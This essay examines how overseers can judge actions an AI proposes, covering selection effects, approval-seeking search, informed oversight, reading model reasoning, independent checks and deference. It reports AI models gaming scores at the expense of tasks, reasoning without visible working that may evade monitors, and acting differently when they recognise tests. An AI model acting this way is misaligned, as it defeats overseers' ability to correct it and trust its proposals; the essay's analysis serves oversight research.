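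A client who understands the adviser's motives can still learn from the recommendation. The recommended fund is one of ten and is $690 worse than average, so the other nine must be about $76 better than average, and the client would do better to pick one of those. The recommendation is much more useful if the client can see the fees. A recommended fund whose fee is $1,000 above average has a return only about $860 above average, so it is slightly worse than average after the fee. If its fee is $1,000 below average, its return is about $2,600 above average, because an adviser who prefers high fees would recommend a low-fee fund only if it were excellent.

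An adviser who expects the client to reason this way may change what they recommend. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) analyzes this problem for advice that takes no money or effort to give and that the client cannot check. In its model, the adviser knows exactly what the client wants to know, but the further apart their aims are, the vaguer the advice becomes. If their aims are far enough apart, the client learns nothing.

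## Judging an action that an AI has proposed

AI agents often suggest actions that someone else has to approve, such as a change to a company's software, a medical treatment or a plan for an experiment. The AI is then the proposer, and the person or program that accepts or rejects the action is the overseer. An overseer usually examines the action and judges how good it seems. If f(a) is the true value of action a, the result is an estimate of E[f(a)] based on what the overseer can see. But the overseer decides only on actions that the AI has put forward, so the average that matters is

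E[f(a) | the AI proposed a]

The two averages are equal if the AI's choice gives no further information about f(a). Usually it gives some, because the AI chose this action over others it considered. As with the fund adviser, a proposal can be worth either more or less than it seems, depending on what the AI knows and what it was looking for.

### A million possible actions

The difference can be large. Suppose an AI has a million possible actions. Of these, 1,000 are good and look good to the overseer. Another 100 are bad but look even better, because the overseer's judgment has flaws that the overseer doesn't know about. The rest look poor. The overseer approves any action that looks good.

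The overseer applies the same standard however the AI chooses an action, and would approve 1,100 of the million actions, of which 1,000 are good and 100 are bad. If the AI draws actions at random, an approved action is good 91% of the time. If it searches for real value, it proposes one of the 1,000 good actions, and an approved action is nearly always good. If it searches for the highest approval score, it proposes one of the 100 bad ones, and an approved action is almost never good.

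For actions that the overseer would approve, Bayes' rule gives

odds of good, given the proposal = odds of good · P(proposed | good) / P(proposed | bad)

Suppose that among the actions an overseer would approve, good ones outnumber bad ones 10 to 1. If the AI is 100 times as likely to propose any particular bad action in this group as any particular good one, the odds that an approved action is good become 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. An overseer who looks only at the action doesn't account for the AI's greater tendency to propose bad ones.

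The damage depends on how hard the AI searches. Suppose it looks at some number of randomly drawn actions and proposes the one with the highest approval score:

| Actions searched | Chance that the overseer approves | Share of approved actions that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 91% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 86% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 37% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 0.005% |

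A moderate search is useful here, as it was with heavy-tailed errors. The chance of getting a good action peaks at about 72%, when the AI looks at roughly 2,400 actions.

Testing the overseer on random actions would give little warning. In a sample of 10,000, the overseer would approve about ten good actions and one bad one, which looks like an acceptable error rate. More than a third of such samples would contain no bad action that the overseer approves.

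### Two perfect Bayesians

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined in *Adequate oversight* (2016) what an overseer needs to know when it rewards an AI according to its own judgment of the AI's actions. The simplest case has two perfect Bayesians, who instantly draw every conclusion that their evidence supports. The AI chooses an action, and the overseer gives it a score equal to its expected value given the overseer's evidence, X. The AI may not know X when it chooses, so it maximizes the score it expects:

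E_A[ E_B[f(a) | X] ]

The subscript A stands for the AI's beliefs and B for the overseer's. This is the expected value of the action under a hybrid prior, which takes the AI's beliefs about what the overseer will have seen and the overseer's beliefs about what that evidence implies:

P(X, f) = P_A(X) · P_B(f | X)

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the overseer's evidence about a new drug will be favorable. The overseer would value the drug at 10 after favorable evidence and at −5 after unfavorable evidence. The expected score is then 0.7 · 10 − 0.3 · 5, or 5.5. The calculation does not use the AI's own opinion of what favorable evidence implies.

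This arrangement works well if the overseer knows at least everything the AI knows. The AI's beliefs then matter only for predicting evidence that it lacks, and the overseer's better-informed beliefs determine everything else. If the two also start from the same prior, then by the law of total expectation the expected score equals the action's expected true value given what the AI knows, so the action that maximizes one also maximizes the other.

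This overseer can ignore the selection, as in Dawid's paradox, because it already has the evidence that determined the AI's choice. Even an AI with bad aims could not, on average, make a proposal look better to this overseer than it is.

The overseer's evidence has to include all of the AI's, however. Knowing more overall is not enough. Suppose an AI chooses among ten actions, each worth x + y, where x and y are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI knows both parts, but the overseer can judge only x. Since y averages zero, the overseer's score for an action is x. These are the averages for three different AIs:

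| The AI picks the action with the highest | Overseer's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| x + y (the true value) | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| x (the overseer's score) | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| x − y | 1.09 | 0 |

Proposals from the first and third AIs look exactly alike to the overseer. Their scores have the same distribution, although the first AI delivers twice what the score suggests and the third does no better than a random pick. Examining x more carefully would not help the overseer tell them apart.

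The gap is smaller when the overseer can judge most of what matters. If the standard deviation of x were 3, so that x accounted for nine tenths of the variance in value, proposals from the first and third AIs would both score 4.38 on average, but the first AI's would be worth 4.87 and the third's 3.89.

The second AI, which pursues the score, delivers exactly what it appears to, even though it doesn't use its knowledge of y. Pursuing the score is harmless here only because every score, even the highest, is a correct conditional expectation. In the example with a million actions, by contrast, the bad actions had the highest scores.

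### Why a smarter overseer can know less

The model fails for real thinkers because they need time to reach conclusions. An AI that compares a million actions learns things about particular ones that the overseer has never considered. Even an overseer who is better informed on every general subject may not know what the AI worked out about the proposed action. The AI's choice then depends on something outside the overseer's evidence, so the overseer can no longer ignore the fact that the AI chose this action.

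Arbital's *Informed oversight* illustrates this with Sudoku. An AI has to fill in part of a puzzle that has many solutions, and its entries are valuable only if they fit a complete solution. The AI solves the whole puzzle and submits part of its solution. The overseer is the better solver, but most of the solutions it finds do not match the AI's entries, so it cannot tell whether those entries can be completed. It would have to give the same score to an equally plausible partial answer that cannot be completed. An AI that learns from these scores has no reason to solve the puzzle first.

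The easy remedy here is to ask for the complete solution. Checking that every row, column and box contains each number once takes a minute, and an honest AI loses nothing by showing its work. A comment on the Arbital page points out that in other cases there is a short proof that an answer is bad but none that it is good. For example, anyone who finds a story's source can prove that the story was copied, but no short document can prove that a story is original.

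Most real proposals have arguments for and against them. An AI that benefits from approval has an incentive to supply the arguments for its proposal, so the comment suggests asking how to elicit the arguments against it. One idea is to reward the AI for useful information about its proposal, but if the AI also chooses the action, it will start to favor actions about which there is a lot to reveal.

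An overseer that rejected every action it did not understand would also reject actions that are good for reasons too difficult to work out, and these are among the main benefits of consulting a capable AI. It is unclear what full understanding would be, since any action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

It is also not enough for overseers to ask whether they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. People who develop a plan usually know why they expect it to work and which alternatives they rejected. Overseers lack this knowledge when an AI proposes the same plan, and a search may have picked the plan because of a flaw that a person would have introduced only by bad luck.

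### Does the AI search for approval?

The worst case in the million-action example assumes that the AI looks for whatever its evaluator rates highest. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that an AI need not work this way. Turner compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about a parent's assessment of how hard they work. Only the second child has a reason to find ways of looking busy. Similarly, an AI that cared about making diamonds would have no reason to look for plans that its own diamond-evaluating process overrates, and would avoid such plans if it recognized them.

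If Turner is right, developers should try to give an AI the right aims directly instead of building one that pursues high evaluations and trying to make the evaluator impossible to fool. In the formula for the odds, an AI with the right aims would no longer be more likely to propose a bad action because the action looks attractive.

Both kinds of AI choose plans by predicting their results, so either can choose a plan because its prediction is too optimistic. Turner's distinction therefore reduces the pressure on the evaluator but doesn't remove the ordinary optimizer's curse. Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the intended aim. A child praised for hard work might come to value difficulty itself, and choose harder and harder courses while their grades fall.

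The search for approval can also happen outside the AI. A developer who samples 10,000 proposals and submits the one that a judge scores highest is searching for approval, even if the AI that wrote them was not optimizing for it. Training has a similar effect when it reinforces whatever behavior scored well.

Current models differ widely in how often they pursue a score at the expense of the task. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, in *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*, reports tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. The figure was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low figures support Turner's view that score-seeking is not inevitable, at least in situations like the ones tested, but the high figures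 show that an overseer cannot assume a model doesn't do it.

### Reading the AI's reasoning

If the overseer could see everything that led the AI to its choice, the overseer's evidence would include the AI's, as in the model with two perfect Bayesians. Arbital discusses this solution and notes that its main requirement is for the overseer to understand something about how the AI thinks. A complete record of a neural network's calculations would include everything that led to the choice, but it would be useless to an overseer who couldn't interpret it.

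Many language models write out reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. This is much easier to read, but it may leave out part of what determined the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could do this only with problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

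An incomplete explanation can be valuable if it makes the proposal easier to check. For example, a completed Sudoku grid proves that the AI's entries fit a solution, however the AI found them. The overseer needs to trust the written reasoning only when it is offered as evidence of why the AI chose the action.

### Checks outside the search

A fresh test of a chosen option gives an unbiased estimate because the new test's error did not influence the choice. Overseers can do the same for an AI's proposal by keeping one check out of both the AI's training and the search that produced the proposal.

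Suppose that, in the example with a million actions, the overseer adds a second check that passes 95% of good actions and 10% of bad ones, and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A good action is 9.5 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so the check multiplies the odds that an approved action is good by 9.5. If the AI has searched 10,000 actions, the share of approved actions that are good rises from 37% to 85%, but if it has searched 100,000, the share rises only from 0.005% to 0.04%. In the second case, the check still blocks nine out of ten bad actions, but nearly all the actions that pass are bad.

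This protection weakens if the AI can submit a new proposal after every rejection. If each bad action has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 22 will pass is about 90%. The second check then becomes part of the search. The same happens more slowly if developers use the check's results to train the next version of the AI.

A check can also become less reliable without such feedback, because the proposer improves. Iyengar examined programs that 17 language models had written for a set of standard problems. A larger set of tests showed which programs were correct. Of the wrong programs, 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, had passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across the models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the share of its wrong programs that passed was 0.97. On a second set of problems, it was 0.95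 across ten models. Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2024.

This pattern can arise without any attempt to fool the tests. A weak model's wrong programs often fail in obvious ways, while a strong model's probably fail mainly in unusual cases, which short test suites tend to leave out. The models are old by current standards, so we can infer little about today's systems from the percentages, but the explanation would apply to any fixed set of tests.

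The tests become easier to pass with a wrong answer, but approval does not necessarily become less reliable, because strong models also give fewer wrong answers. Suppose every correct program passes, and combine Iyengar's two percentages with some invented success rates:

| Model | Correct on the first try | Wrong programs that pass | Passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 1.5% | 88% |
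| Strong, on easy problems | 90% | 31% | 97% |
| Strong, on hard problems | 10% | 31% | 26% |

The strong model's programs are safer to approve when the problems are easy. But when the problems are as hard for it as the weak model's problems were for the weak model, most of its programs that pass are wrong. People are likely to give a better model harder work, so they may see little of the improvement shown in the middle row.

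If a check gives scores on a continuous scale, an overseer can adjust the cutoff for each AI, which a pass/fail test does not allow. Iyengar compared wrong answers to math problems from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar then reset the cutoff for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The difference disappeared, with only 9 of the 19 reward models passing more of the larger model's wrong answers. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. An overseer who changes to a new AI should therefore measure the checks again on that AI before relying on them.

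### Keeping a record of results

The most direct approach is to carry out approved proposals and record how many turn out well. This measures E[f(a) | the AI proposed a, the overseer approved a] without any theory of the AI's aims. If 300 approved proposals all turn out well, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, provided future cases resemble those 300.

That proviso covers the AI, the tasks and the strength of the search. In the example with a million actions, an overseer might build a long record with an AI that searches 1,000 actions, and find that 86% of approved actions are good. If someone then gives the AI ten times as much computing power, the figure falls to 37%, although neither the AI's aims nor the overseer's standards have changed. The record would show the decline only after the bad actions had taken place.

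Past records also provide little evidence about rare disasters. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million successes without a failure. For some actions a single failure is unacceptable, and for others the result takes years to appear.

Often nobody can check the result. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of a research project. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Ding and colleagues found no system based on language models that had demonstrated an externally validated check within its own research loop. Without such evidence, the number of an AI's findings that reviewers approved measures only the reviewers' approval.

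An AI may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Fudenberg and Liang, economists who study advice from AI systems of unknown alignment, cite a 2024 model in which the AI has imperfect memory and cannot tell tests from real tasks. In that model, with enough tests, a misaligned AI either makes a revealing mistake or behaves well to avoid detection. This result depends on the AI being unable to recognize the tests.

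### Limiting what the AI can influence

Overseers can compare an AI's claims with established facts, but this rules out less than one might expect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a risky treatment that helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody.

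Suppose an attribute divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the doctor asks an AI how it relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI says so. The doctor treats them and gains 0.4 per patient in the population. But a misaligned AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the known share of patients who need treatment. The doctor then treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6 per patient in the population.

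Fudenberg and Liang show that the doctor can limit the harm by choosing what information to give the AI. Suppose only 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI receives an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. A false report can lead the doctor to treat the 1% but not the 99%, because the doctor would treat the larger group only if at least half of them needed treatment, which contradicts the known 25%. The worst possible loss is therefore 0.01, and the best possible gain is also 0.01.

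Letting the AI influence more patients increases both the gain in the best case and the loss in the worst case. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the patients in each group need treatment, the loss rises at a constant rate as the gain rises. With the payoffs in this example, a doctor who gives more weight to the best case should then let the AI use fully informative attributes, and one who gives more weight to the worst case should not use the AI. When the groups are more evenly divided, a misaligned AI has more freedom to lie, and an intermediate amount of information can be best.

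Like the limit on a quantilizer, this bound holds even if nobody can detect the bad advice, and it also limits the benefit of good advice. The bound assumes a known maximum loss per patient. If one approved action could cause unlimited damage, restricting how many actions the AI can influence would not be enough.

### When to defer to a more knowledgeable AI

At the other extreme, someone might let an AI make all their decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies when this makes sense for a person who is unsure what the AI believes and wants.

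They start with an AI that shares the person's values. An earlier theorem states that the person should be willing to hand over every possible decision exactly when, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

Philosophers call this condition total trust. It requires that, for any option X and amount t, the person expects X to be worth at least t on average in the selected cases where the AI expects it to be worth at least t. To see why this is necessary, suppose the condition fails for some X and t, and the AI must choose between X and receiving t for certain. The AI takes X whenever it expects at least t, but in those cases the person expects X to average less than t and would do better to insist on the certain amount.

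The requirement is stricter if the AI's values may also differ from the person's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, given a sufficiently rich set of possible acts, handing over every decision is rational only if the AI shares every preference between acts that the person would have after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants. They conclude that this demands nearly perfect alignment, which people will rarely have reason to expect.

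Handing over a limited set of decisions requires much less. In one of their examples, a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be able to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price they do not yet know. The AI will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, but the person believes the AI is far too cautious, and that rain is certain if the estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%.

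Letting the AI decide is never worse than deciding alone, whatever the ticket's price. At 50 cents, someone deciding alone expects to gain nothing, while the AI buys only when it is going to rain and gains 25 cents on average. Below 40 cents the AI always buys, and above 60 cents it never does, just as the person would have done alone. At 90 cents, someone who knew that the AI's forecast was 60% would want to buy, and the AI would refuse. That disagreement rules out total trust, but it is no reason to take this decision away from the AI.

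An AI may also have options that people lack, and may bring about situations that people would never face. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compare the average result over the problems the AI would encounter with the average over the problems the person would encounter. A capable AI can get better results on average than the person even if its aims are somewhat different, just as a financial adviser can be worth the fee. But even an AI with perfect judgment can get worse results if its involvement leads to worse problems.

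Herrmann and colleagues treat both parties as ideal reasoners who maximize expected value. They acknowledge that neural networks are rarely like this, but expect the conditions to be harder to meet with less transparent systems. An overseer who can veto each proposal is in a stronger position than someone who hands over every decision. For any one proposal, the overseer needs to know only whether actions like this one from this AI are better on average than doing nothing.

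### Judging research proposals

An overseer's own judgment matters most when results are slow or expensive to obtain, as in research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and it uses only scores in which the researchers were confident.

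Such clear differences should make the choices relatively easy. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the models were statistically close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

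With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of models means little. The type of pair seems to matter more. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right in only about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in such pairs, models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question. A system that generates several plans for one task and has a model pick the best relies on this kind of comparison.

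The researchers' preferences may also be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, and experts often disagree. Researchers agreed with each other only an estimated 53% of the time before the discussions and without the filter for confidence.

Models are much better at designing experiments when they can see the results. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model planned experiments, a separate program ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time, although the 95% confidence interval for this advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times. It cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

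The two tests differ too much to show that models propose research better than they judge it. In Sherburn's test, a bad idea produces a bad result and the model can try something else, whereas a judge in TASTE sees only the text of two proposals. Where a small trial is easy and safe to run, an overseer will probably learn more by running one than by asking another model which proposal looks better.
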